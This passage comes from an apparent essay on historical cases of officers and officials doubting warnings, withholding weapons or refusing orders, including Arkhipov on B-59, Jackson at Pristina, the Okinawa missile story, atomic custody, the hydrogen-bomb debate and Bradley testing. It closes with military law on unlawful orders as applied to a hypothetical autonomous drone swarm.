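Two other B-59 veterans, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, describe a second crisis after the submarine surfaced that night. Peace News summarises the version in the historian Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, which draws on their accounts. They agree with Orlov that Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready while the submarine was submerged, then changed his mind. But they add that an American patrol plane then flew over the surfaced boat, shining a searchlight and, as Leonenko remembered it, firing its guns. Savitsky thought he was under attack, climbed down and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo again, this time against the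 destroyer Cony. The signals officer was following him down but got stuck with his searchlight. Arkhipov, still up on the bridge, saw the Cony flashing an apology for the plane's behaviour and shouted down to stop.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a different account. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a private research group in Washington that publishes declassified records, Ketov said that the signals officer had blocked Savitsky's own way down. Arkhipov called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov, Leonenko and Mikhailov did not see what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the tower.

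Vasili Arkhipov stopped one, and he spoke publicly about the incident once, at a conference in Moscow in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said that a plane's searchlights blinded the people on the submarine's bridge just before it opened fire, and that the commander, Savitsky, "physically could not give any orders". By the time Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov said that without the shock of the light, Savitsky might have ordered an emergency dive and never learned that the shots were only warnings. He did not mention preparing a nuclear torpedo or any role of his own.

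The archive takes this talk as implicit confirmation of the near-launch. It could also be read as a denial, since a captain who could not give any orders could not have ordered a torpedo into its tube. But Arkhipov had a motive for leaving things out. He opened the talk by accusing the newspaper that first published the story of trying to defame Soviet military leaders.

Even the gunfire is uncertain. Drent points out that the carrier's Tracker aircraft had no machine guns and that their crews reported no firing. Leonenko remembered a different aircraft, a Neptune, and a signalman on the Cony remembered it dropping incendiary devices to light its photographs. Men coming out of a dark submarine could easily have mistaken these for shots, although Arkhipov spoke of more than 300 shells.

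It also matters whether the officers knew that the explosive charges were a signal to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signal, and Drent writes that Savitsky had received the procedure through the Soviet navy's broadcast. But the submarine commanders later said in interviews that they never got it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). If the message arrived, Arkhipov could remind the captain of something they both knew; otherwise he was guessing, at least until the boat surfaced, that the Americans meant no harm.

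Many retellings include a rule that Arkhipov and two other officers had to agree before a nuclear torpedo could be fired. Peace News treats the rule as established, but the better sources conflict on what authorisation was needed. Alexander Mozgovoi, the Russian journalist who interviewed Orlov, wrote that only a special order from the defence minister could authorise the nuclear torpedoes, and one of the other captains reportedly found the same rule in his sealed instructions. The National Security Archive instead describes oral instructions that let captains use the weapon if an American attack holed the hull. The written instruction that Arkhipov quoted in 1997 allowed conventional weapons on orders from the navy's commander-in-chief or in response to an armed attack, and the part he quoted did not mention other officers' consent.

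If the defence minister had to approve, Savitsky had no right to fire, whatever Arkhipov thought. If the oral instructions applied, Savitsky could have fired lawfully after serious damage to the hull, and Arkhipov might have had no formal power to stop him. But Savitsky had good reason to listen to Arkhipov whether or not three officers had to agree, because Arkhipov was chief of staff of the whole submarine brigade and had lived through a reactor accident on another submarine the year before.

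Several other people could also have stopped a launch. Maslennikov could have objected, and the officer who travelled with the torpedo could have delayed it. By every account, Savitsky gave up the idea himself after someone calmed him. The Cony's captain also helped, if the story of the apology is true.

No written record from the time mentions any of this. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention an incident on B-59, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that they meant to keep it secret. Radchenko told Meduza that he had hoped to find something in files the Russian defence ministry released in 2022, but found nothing. As he noted, that does not prove the story false.

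Historians have drawn different conclusions from the same testimony. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, says luck, more than anything else, saved the world in 1962. Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compares nine contradictory accounts and concludes that neither luck nor any single man deserves the credit. Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, endorses another historian's view that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small".

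Three men from the crew support the claim that Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready under water and then changed his mind. That order was still some way from an order to fire. A nuclear explosion at sea would not have led automatically to a general war, since Khrushchev and Kennedy were both trying to avoid one, but it would have made their task far harder. Arkhipov probably helped to remove a real danger, but the claim that he alone saved the world goes well beyond the evidence.

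Soviet commanders gave the returning crews a cool reception. Arkhipov recalled an admiral telling them that nobody had expected them back alive. His career did not suffer, and he became a vice admiral and ran a naval academy before he retired. He died in 1998, four years before the story became famous.

### Jackson at Pristina airfield

The dispute at Pristina is much easier to follow because both generals involved wrote about it. In June 1999 NATO ended its bombing of Yugoslavia and prepared to send peacekeepers into Kosovo. Russia wanted to take part without serving under NATO. Before the NATO troops arrived, about 200 Russian soldiers drove in from Bosnia and occupied the airfield outside Pristina, Kosovo's main city.

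General Wesley Clark, NATO's American supreme commander in Europe, feared that Russia would fly in thousands more troops and carve out its own sector. He told Lieutenant General Sir Michael Jackson, the British commander of the peacekeeping force, to block the runways. In his memoir *Soldier* (2007), Jackson recalls telling Clark at an angry meeting on 13 June that he was not going to start the Third World War for him.

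Clark was Jackson's superior in NATO, but countries that lend troops to NATO keep ultimate command of them, so Jackson also answered to London. He telephoned General Sir Charles Guthrie, the head of Britain's armed forces, who agreed with him, and within hours Britain had vetoed the order. General Hugh Shelton, the most senior American officer, did not want a confrontation either. Without support in London or Washington, Clark could not enforce the order.

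Clark defends his plan in *Waging Modern War* (2001). Parking vehicles on a runway is not an attack, and he thought the Russians would back down if NATO acted firmly. Letting them bring in reinforcements could have led to a divided Kosovo and a longer confrontation. Jackson thought that putting armoured vehicles in front of Russian soldiers could start a fight by accident, and that the risk was unnecessary because the Russians were few, isolated and short of supplies.

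The outcome favoured Jackson, partly because other governments helped. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria refused to let Russian transport planes through their airspace, so the reinforcements never came. Jackson visited the Russian commander and shared a flask of whisky with him, and British troops helped the Russians with food and water. On 18 June, the United States and Russia agreed on how Russian troops would join the peacekeeping force. Clark's argument would look much stronger if the three governments had opened their airspace.

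We can't know whether blocking the runway would have led to shooting, and a skirmish over an airfield would have been a long way from a world war. The order may also have become more violent as it was passed down. James Blunt, later a well-known singer, was a young captain at the head of the British column. He told the BBC in 2010 that he was instructed to overpower the Russians, and that he would have refused even at the risk of a court martial. Neither general describes such an order. If Blunt remembered correctly, the soldiers at the airfield faced a more dangerous decision than the one their commanders were arguing about.

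Jackson's career did not visibly suffer, and he became head of the British Army in 2003. Clark had to give up his NATO command in 2000, earlier than he had expected, although he had also quarrelled with the Pentagon over the conduct of the war.

### The Okinawa story

Another reported refusal was far more dramatic, but it may never have happened. In *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (2015), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Aaron Tovish reported the memories of John Bordne, who had serviced nuclear cruise missiles for the US Air Force on the Japanese island of Okinawa. Bordne said that his site received a launch order in the early hours of 28 October 1962 and that the codes matched.

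The senior officer on the shift, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious because the armed forces had not gone to their highest state of alert, as they should have before a nuclear launch, and most of the targets on one crew's list were outside the Soviet Union. He told the crews to wait and phoned for confirmation. One lieutenant wanted to launch anyway, so Bassett sent two armed men with orders to shoot him if he tried. After more calls, an order to stand down arrived.

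If this is true, Bassett did more than any of the other four, because he held back an order that had passed its formal check and was ready to have a fellow officer killed to keep it from being carried out. But Bassett died in 2011, before the story was published, and Bordne is the only witness who has told it in full under his own name. Later in 2015, other veterans of the missile unit told the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that nothing of the kind had happened and that too many people would have known about it for it to stay secret. No launch order or court-martial record has surfaced to support Bordne's account.

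Bordne's claim that the site was at DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of alert, fits badly with the known history. During the crisis only the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's long-range bombers and missiles, went to that level, and the Okinawa missiles belonged to a different command. Bordne was an old man when he gave his account and may have misremembered the number, but Bassett's reasoning in the story depends on the alert level.

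Secrecy could explain the missing documents, and people who would have been embarrassed may have kept quiet, but someone defending an invented story could say the same. The B-59 story also relies on old men's memories, but several crew members describe the captain's outburst, and the logs of American destroyers establish the date and place of the pursuit. No evidence outside the testimony connects the supposed Okinawa order to a real event. Until a document or more named witnesses appear, Bordne's account should not count as evidence that missile crews refuse to launch.

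### Doubting a warning, withholding consent and refusing an order

These cases are often told together as stories of disobedience, although the officers did quite different things.

| What the person did | Case | The decision | Who else could have stopped the action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted a warning | Petrov, 1983 | Judged a missile alarm false | At least three levels of command above him | A superior confirmed the alarm; the reasoning is Petrov's own account |
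| Doubted a warning | Perroots, 1983 | Advised against raising the alert | Minter and NATO commanders | His letter and a declassified review; the level of danger is in dispute |
| Withheld consent, if the rules required it | Arkhipov, 1962 | Helped dissuade the captain from using a nuclear torpedo | The captain, the political officer and the torpedo officer | Conflicting memories and no written record of the incident |
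| Refused a direct order | Jackson, 1999 | Would not block the runways | Guthrie in London and Shelton in Washington | Memoirs from both sides |
| Held back an apparently valid order | Bassett, 1962 | Said to have delayed a nuclear launch | The centre that sent the order | One named witness, whom other veterans contradict |

The clearest feature the four accepted cases share is that each officer had a tolerable alternative. Petrov could have corrected himself if radar had picked up missiles, though his side would have lost some minutes of warning. Perroots could keep watching, Savitsky could surface, and Jackson could leave the Russians at their airfield. None of them had to accept a certain disaster for his own side to avoid a possible one for everybody.

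They also had some time, though the amount varied. Jackson had hours and a telephone, and Perroots could keep reviewing his advice while the exercise went on. Petrov had minutes, and if there was a second crisis on B-59, Arkhipov had perhaps less. He may have got the time he needed because a man was stuck in a hatch.

Independent evidence helped most of these officers. Petrov compared the alarm with what he knew about American war plans. Arkhipov, in the version with the apology, could see the destroyer's signal lamp when the captain could not. Jackson knew how weak the Russian force was. Perroots was the exception, because he lacked evidence that would have made him less willing to hold back.

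Rank mattered most when there was a superior to resist. Petrov was only a lieutenant colonel, but judging the alarm was his job that night. Perroots had been asked for his opinion. Arkhipov was dealing with a captain who was not his superior. Only Jackson had a commander who kept insisting, and Jackson was himself a general who could appeal to another chain of command. The record is therefore much better evidence that officers will question an alarm than that they will defy an order, even before considering that successful refusals are the ones people hear about.

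The brigade commander deciding whether to activate the forty drones over the river valley would have some of these advantages. The commander would have forty minutes, which is longer than Petrov had, and could call for newer pictures. But waiting would be harder to accept, because the enemy vehicles might escape and attack someone else. If the commander ordered a junior operator to switch on the swarm, the operator would be in Jackson's position but without his rank or his telephone line to London.

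## When have officials withheld a weapon the armed forces wanted?

Officials who decide whether a new weapon may enter service have months to do so, whereas Petrov had minutes to judge an alarm. They argue through memoranda, test reports and meetings. People in the American government have fought over weapons this way before. Some tried to keep atomic bombs in civilian hands or to prevent the development of the hydrogen bomb, and an Air Force colonel tried to make the Army test its troop carrier by shooting at it.

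### Who should hold the atomic bombs?

After the Second World War, Congress transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Its five commissioners took charge of the country's atomic bombs at the start of 1947. The chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, only the president could order the AEC to hand bombs to the armed forces.

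The Atomic Energy Commission had few bombs to hand over. In April 1947 its chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Harry Truman that there were about 13, none of them assembled, according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The commission and the armed forces then argued over custody, meaning who would store, guard, inspect and repair the bombs. Both accepted that the president would decide whether to use them.

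In November 1947 the committee that linked the armed forces with the Atomic Energy Commission asked for the finished bombs. According to *The Formative Years*, an official history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the committee argued that in a surprise attack the forces would have to collect their most powerful weapon from the Commission before they could respond. Crews also needed to be familiar with the bombs they would use. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the forces' atomic weapons unit, added that when two masters control one function, "there is room for failure to act".

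The AEC at first gave a technical reason for keeping the bombs. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought they were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. This was a poor reason to refuse for long, because soldiers could hardly learn to maintain bombs that the AEC would not let them keep. By June 1948 Lilienthal was arguing instead that custody was a question of civilian control that only the president could settle.

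Donald Carpenter, an arms company executive who had become chairman of the liaison committee, proposed a compromise. The military would hold the bombs, but an order to take them out of storage would have to go down two separate chains of command, so no officer below the secretary of defense could issue it alone. The AEC turned him down on 18 June. Six days later the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, which made the military's warnings about a sudden war much harder to dismiss.

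Both sides met Truman on 21 July. The meeting lasted fifteen minutes, according to Lilienthal's notes, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948). Lilienthal told Truman that the technical points mattered less than broad policy, which Truman had to weigh as head of the government as well as commander of the forces. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, complained that spending 98 percent of the atomic energy money on weapons made no sense if the country wasn't going to use them. Lilienthal thought this could hardly have reassured a president who was unsure whether to trust the military with the bomb.

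Lilienthal was a partisan witness, but his main opponent, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal, described Truman's attitude similarly. According to Forrestal's note, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), Truman said that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it.

Truman ruled for the AEC two days later. His budget director, James Webb, had advised him that other countries might see a transfer as secret preparation for war, and that the Air Force and Navy were still fighting over which would deliver the bomb. Truman told Forrestal that "political considerations" ruled out an immediate transfer, but that he might reconsider after the November election. According to Carpenter, Forrestal took the defeat so personally that he talked of resigning. CrimeReads links Truman's stance to a strong wish never to see the bomb used again.

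### How custody passed to the military

The AEC already had less control over the bombs than Truman's ruling suggested. By 1950 one storage site had 11 AEC employees and about 500 military personnel. The military personnel did much of the inspection and maintenance, and the AEC had no plan to do this work without them.

In July 1950, soon after the Korean War began, Truman started sending bomb assemblies without their nuclear cores to overseas bases and an aircraft carrier. In April 1951 he approved the first transfer of cores, for storage on Guam. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, learned of the request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided. In September 1952 Truman approved a general statement that the Defense Department should have custody of the weapons stored abroad and of as many at home as it needed to be ready for war (*Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic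 Weapons*, 1952, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*).

President Dwight Eisenhower transferred many more nuclear weapons to the military, but in 1955 he kept bombs above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), even at military bases and on ships. Because putting a civilian custodian on every ship proved impractical, the AEC appointed the ships' captains as its custodians, although civilian custody was meant to keep the bombs out of military hands.

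The armed forces had a reasonable complaint about delay. A practice alert in June 1955 showed serious hold-ups in the procedure for releasing bombs from AEC custody. The next year Eisenhower approved an automatic transfer of all finished bombs if any of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, with no need to ask him first. He also gave the forces advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, which made an exception even to the principle Truman had insisted on.

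Eisenhower transferred the large bombs to the military in 1959, which left the AEC with less than a fifth of the stockpile. In 1966 the AEC itself proposed giving up the rest. It no longer saw a practical purpose in keeping the weapons, and it expected to save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. The transfer went through in 1967.

Lilienthal's victory kept every complete bomb in civilian custody for less than three years, and some for nineteen. No surprise attack came in that time, so nobody learned how much the arrangement would have hampered the forces in a war. Lilienthal had a stronger case in 1948, when there were about fifty bombs and soldiers were still learning to handle them, than his successors had in 1956. By the 1960s, aircraft and missiles had cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes. If the forces had to be able to fire that quickly, two-step custody had become a real danger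 to readiness.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The atomic bombs of the 1940s released energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which officials called the Super, would use one of these explosions to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and designers can keep adding it, so the size of the explosion is limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry.

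The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than American intelligence had forecast. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), called for an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The AEC put the question to its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. Eight of its nine members met in Washington at the end of October, and all eight advised against an all-out programme.

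In the same report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended studies of how to produce more bomb material and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not asking for disarmament. It also gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years.

They objected mainly to the Super's explosive power. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and to destroy 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly because the radius of blast damage increases roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful has ten times the radius and destroys a hundred times the area. Few military targets cover hundreds of square miles, so using the Super would kill enormous numbers of civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce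 one. If the Soviet Union built it anyway, they argued, America could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet response. They wrote that Truman should invite other countries to promise not to develop the hydrogen bomb, and that American instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the promise. Such a promise would have been simpler to check than one about AI weapons, because a huge explosion is much easier to notice than a change in a drone's software.

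The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable". They valued an American bomb mainly for its political and psychological effect and hoped it would deter a war. They dismissed the moral objection, writing that it was folly to argue whether one weapon was more immoral than another, since war itself was immoral and the blame lay with whoever started it. They did not address the committee's point that a bomb can be too large to aim at anything except a population. But they were right that restraint by one side would not remove the threat from the other.

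### How Truman overruled the committee

The AEC voted three to two against developing the bomb. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the commissioners then told Truman the problem "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission". They were probably right, but this left the decision to people over whom the scientists had little influence. Truman gave it to Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who supported it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson.

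Acheson's adviser Paul Nitze suggested a middle course. The AEC would find out whether the bomb could work, but the government would put off any decision on production while it reviewed its wider policy. Acheson liked this. Johnson lost patience in January and sent Truman a paper by the Joint Chiefs without going through the other two. Truman said it "made a lot of sense".

When the three men met on 31 January 1950, Johnson had the sentence on postponing production removed, and Lilienthal reluctantly signed. They went straight to the White House, where Lilienthal began to explain his doubts. Truman interrupted to ask whether the Russians could build the bomb. Everyone said they could, and Truman told them to go ahead, overriding the advice the committee had given three months earlier.

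Truman ordered a crash programme only after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb and confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. On 10 March Truman made the hydrogen bomb a matter of the highest urgency and approved preparations for producing its materials in quantity.

The United States set off its first thermonuclear device, with a yield of 10.4 megatons, in November 1952. The Soviet Union reached 1.6 megatons three years later. Oppenheimer's committee had seriously misjudged Soviet progress, doubting that the country would build such a weapon within a decade. The Office of the Secretary of Defense dates the start of the Soviet project to about 1 November 1949, before Truman had made any decision, so American restraint alone would probably not have prevented a Soviet thermonuclear bomb.

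Whether America needed its own hydrogen bomb so soon is a separate question. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argues in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee was basically correct. The United States also tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons in November 1952, which supports his view. That bomb was more powerful than the first Soviet device with some features of a hydrogen bomb, which yielded 200 to 300 kilotons in August 1953. A slower American programme would therefore still have left the country able to destroy Soviet cities. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted might have failed, but Truman never offered it, so the strongest part of the advice was never tested.

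In 1954 the AEC, by then under Strauss, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that dealt at length with his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

### Burton and the Bradley tests

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries an infantry squad into battle and supports it with a cannon and anti-tank missiles. In the early 1980s the Army was buying thousands of them. Critics feared that a single hit could set off the fuel and ammunition packed around the soldiers.

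Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer in the office of the secretary of defense, oversaw a programme of live-fire tests that began in 1984. He wanted the Army to fire Soviet weapons at Bradley fighting vehicles loaded for combat. He could watch the tests and report on them but had no power to stop the Army buying the vehicle.

The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had a respectable argument against him. Its engineers already knew that large anti-tank weapons would go through the Bradley's armour, so they thought a spectacular test would wreck an expensive vehicle only to confirm it. They preferred controlled shots at particular parts, which would improve the computer models they used to predict damage. The Army also said that the Bradley would fight alongside tanks and that the combined teams did well. *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle*, in the Los Angeles Times, replied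 that this claim rested on training exercises, which were not designed to measure the vehicles' performance.

Burton had a stronger case about what the early tests left out. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress, found in *Concerns About the Army's Vulnerability Testing* that the Army had chosen conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable and had left expected casualties out of its report. The testers had avoided shots that could directly hit the stored ammunition, so a computer model built on their results cannot show how often a real hit would burn the crew.

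Burton testified about the tests to a House subcommittee on 28 January 1986, at a hearing where the Army's vice chief of staff also testified. In his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), Burton says the Air Force had earlier tried to post him to Alaska but backed down when members of Congress protested. In 1986 it gave him a choice between a post in Ohio and retirement, and he retired.

GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) reports that a second round of tests began in March 1986, but the Army suspended it during a disagreement with the Defense Department. Production continued, and GAO estimated that the Army would have bought 5,000 of the planned 6,882 vehicles by the time the tests finished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

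Because of the tests, the Army added armour and linings to catch flying fragments, and moved some of the ammunition. In the 1991 Gulf War it lost 20 Bradleys, 17 of them to American fire. Supporters of the vehicle can point out that the enemy destroyed only three, while Burton's supporters can point out that many of the Bradleys in that war had the improvements he had pushed for. Iraqi troops were also a much weaker opponent than the Soviet army both sides had been arguing about.

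### The testing laws

Congress had already decided that the armed services should not be the only judges of their weapons. In 1983 it created a director of operational testing, which means trying weapons with ordinary troops in conditions close to combat. The Senate must confirm the director, who reports to the secretary of defense and Congress. A major weapon may not go into full production until the director has told both whether the tests were adequate and the weapon works. The secretary can still buy a weapon after a bad report, because the director has no veto.

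In August 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after tests showed that it added too little to the Army's existing defences.

The dispute over the Bradley led to a second law in November 1986. Before a new armoured vehicle or aircraft with a crew can go into full production, testers must fire at it with the kinds of munitions it is likely to face in combat. It must be loaded with the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials it would carry in battle, as Burton had asked. The secretary of defense can waive the full test only by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. Congress put live-fire testing under the operational testing director in 1994. The director's office still exists, but the Pentagon cut its staff by about half in 2025.

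A legal duty to test did not guarantee good tests. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987), a review that Congress required, found that the Army planned to fire too few rounds from some likely weapons in its next Bradley tests for the results to mean much statistically. If a missile destroyed the vehicle in 30 percent of hits, five test hits would still all fail to destroy it about one time in six. The Army's engineers were therefore right that they needed models as well as live shots. The plans also left out mock battles against helicopters or a mainly armoured force, although GAO notes that the Army's eventual report covered tank-heavy battles.

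### Authority and allies

The law favored Lilienthal because the bombs could not be moved until Truman signed an order, so the armed forces had to make the case for moving them. Burton, by contrast, had to argue while the factory kept delivering Bradleys, and his findings became less useful with every month of disagreement. The 1986 law required later vehicles to be tested before full production.

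These officials did not keep their superiors' support for long. Truman backed Lilienthal in 1948, sided against him on the hydrogen bomb eighteen months later, and began to transfer custody to the military in the summer of 1950. Oppenheimer's committee depended on Lilienthal, who was outnumbered once Acheson agreed with Johnson. Burton's most useful allies were in Congress, outside his chain of command. They could not save his career, but they wrote a rule that bound his superiors after he left.

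Directive 3000.09 gives today's officials an advantage similar to Lilienthal's, because an autonomous weapon that needs senior review cannot go ahead until three officials sign. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, whereas only Congress can repeal the testing laws. However, the live-fire law would do little about the most important faults in the swarm of forty drones. Congress passed it to protect American soldiers inside their vehicles. For munitions, the required tests mainly measure whether the warhead destroys its target, so a drone that dived on a tractor and blew it up would pass.

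## When may a soldier or official lawfully refuse an order?

Lilienthal, Oppenheimer and Burton fought over weapons for months or years without disobeying anyone. An operator ordered to switch on the forty drones may have only a few minutes to decide, and armed forces around the world treat disobeying a lawful order as a crime. Frank Rosenblatt, a former military lawyer, said on a Lawfare podcast that a Starbucks worker who disobeys might get fired but won't be prosecuted. The operator's legal position depends on whether the order is lawful, which a judge will decide only later.

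### What an American soldier risks either way

US military courts presume that an order to carry out a military duty is lawful unless it is "patently illegal", such as an order to commit a crime. *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), the Orders Project's guide for lawyers who advise troops, reprints the main rules. In less obvious cases, the accused can try to persuade the judge that the order was unlawful. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer can bring five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge, or death in wartime. Two operators who refuse together may also face a mutiny charge if they meant to override lawful authority.

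A soldier who obeys an unlawful order often has a defence. Under Rule 916(d) of the court-martial rules, obedience excuses an offence unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Prosecutors must disprove this defence beyond reasonable doubt, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces (2010) explained in the case of an Army dog handler convicted of mistreating detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

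| The order is | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No crime | A crime |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Excused, unless the soldier knew | No crime, if the judge agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | No excuse for the resulting crime | No crime |

When the law is in doubt, these rules encourage soldiers to obey. Suppose an operator thinks an order is 70 percent likely to be unlawful, but its unlawfulness isn't obvious. Refusing leaves a 30 percent risk that a judge will find the order lawful and the operator guilty. Obeying carries much less risk, because the operator only suspects that the order is unlawful and doesn't know it. The usual justification is that combat leaves no time for fine legal distinctions. War on the Rocks presents Rule 916(d) as protection for soldiers who would otherwise risk a court martial whether they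 obeyed or refused.

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says troops must refuse orders that would clearly violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people, but need not screen orders for questionable legal points. An analysis in Lawfare notes that the military code does not make failing to disobey a crime. In practice, the duty to disobey means that a soldier who shoots prisoners on command is tried for murder and cannot use the order as a defense.

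Courts have also kept the duty to disobey narrow. In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia because he thought the deployment was illegal. The military appeals court upheld his conviction in 2001 and would not consider whether the president could lawfully send him there. It repeated an earlier ruling that the duty applies only when the ordered act is itself a crime and no rational person could doubt that it is. Courts would probably respond the same way to a soldier who thinks the government's whole policy on AI weapons is illegal.

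### My Lai, Kafr Qasim and the Rome Statute

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, said his captain had ordered him to kill everyone there, but the captain denied it. A court martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people, and the U.S. Court of Military Appeals upheld the verdict in *United States, Appellee v William L. Calley, Jr* (1973).

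The trial judge had told the jury to consider whether Calley actually knew that the orders were unlawful, taking into account his rank, schooling, training and experience in Vietnam. Even if he didn't know, they had to convict him if a person of ordinary sense would have known. The appeal court thought anyone would have recognised an order to kill unresisting villagers as illegal. In his dissent in *United States v. Calley*, Chief Judge Darden objected that the ordinary-sense test could let juries convict soldiers who lacked ordinary understanding, and he wanted a more lenient rule.

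In a Gallup poll cited in *The Defense of Superior Orders*, 79 percent disapproved of the verdict against Calley and 9 percent approved. President Nixon had him moved from prison to house arrest, and Calley spent about three years in confinement, mostly in his own quarters. No court convicted anyone else for the killings. American courts have enforced the rule on manifestly unlawful orders less strictly than it is written.

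Israeli law has a better-known phrase for such orders, which arose from the killings at Kafr Qasim. On 29 October 1956, the first day of the Suez war, Israeli border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers there as they came home from work. The army had brought forward a curfew at about half an hour's notice, and the victims hadn't heard of it. The police had orders to shoot anyone outdoors after the curfew began, but officers in some nearby villages let latecomers go home.

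Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote in the 1958 judgment that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying above it as a warning. The illegality had to be plain to anyone whose eye was not blind and whose heart was not corrupt, not only to lawyers. The court sent several of the men to prison, but all were free by 1960, and the brigade commander later received only a token fine.

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person who commits a crime under orders is responsible for it unless three conditions all hold: the person had a legal duty to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. This rule does not extend to war crimes, the crimes a badly aimed drone attack would most likely involve,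 so an operator could still raise the defence of superior orders.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute covers only when obeying an order excuses a crime. It does not give anyone a right to refuse an order, and the United States, Israel, Russia and China have not joined the International Criminal Court. An operator who refuses to launch a swarm of AI weapons has to rely on national law.

### Four orders about AI weapons

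Suppose a commander orders the operator to send the drones into a market full of civilians, with no military target nearby. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, so the operator may refuse and would have no excuse for obeying. Real orders are seldom that explicit. If the commander says that everyone in the area is a fighter, and the operator has no way to check, the order no longer looks manifestly unlawful. It would look manifestly unlawful again if the operator could see children there on a live video feed.

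The second order is to activate a weapon known to mistake civilians for fighters. Suppose the army adapts the swarm to hunt people on foot, and in tests the software mistook one unarmed man in ten for a fighter. If thirty farmers are in the search area, the commander should expect the drones to attack about three of them. The same drones would attack no civilians if they searched a ridge that every civilian had left.

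An order to launch over the farmers is probably unlawful. Attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and they may not use a weapon that they can't direct at a military target. But a defender of the order could argue that soldiers also mistake farmers for fighters, perhaps more often, and that the law accepts some civilian deaths that are not excessive compared with the military gain. A critic would answer that this allowance covers civilians near a target, whereas these drones would be aiming at the farmers. If competent lawyers can disagree about this, the order is hard to call manifestly unlawful.

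Much then depends on what the operator knows. An operator who has read the test report and can see the farmers has a strong case for refusing the order and a weak excuse for obeying it. If the operator has only heard rumours about the software, refusing is harder to defend and obeying is easier to excuse. This gives an army a perverse reason to keep test results from its operators, since knowing less makes it safer for them to obey.

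An untested weapon may be even more dangerous than one with a known fault, but an order to activate it is harder to refuse because the operator has no known fault to point to. The operator's best argument would be procedural, since Directive 3000.09 requires testing and an American order can be unlawful if it contradicts a higher authority. The Orders Project quotes a 1969 judgment that mentions an Army regulation on soldiers' manuscripts that was partly illegal because it violated a Defense Department directive.

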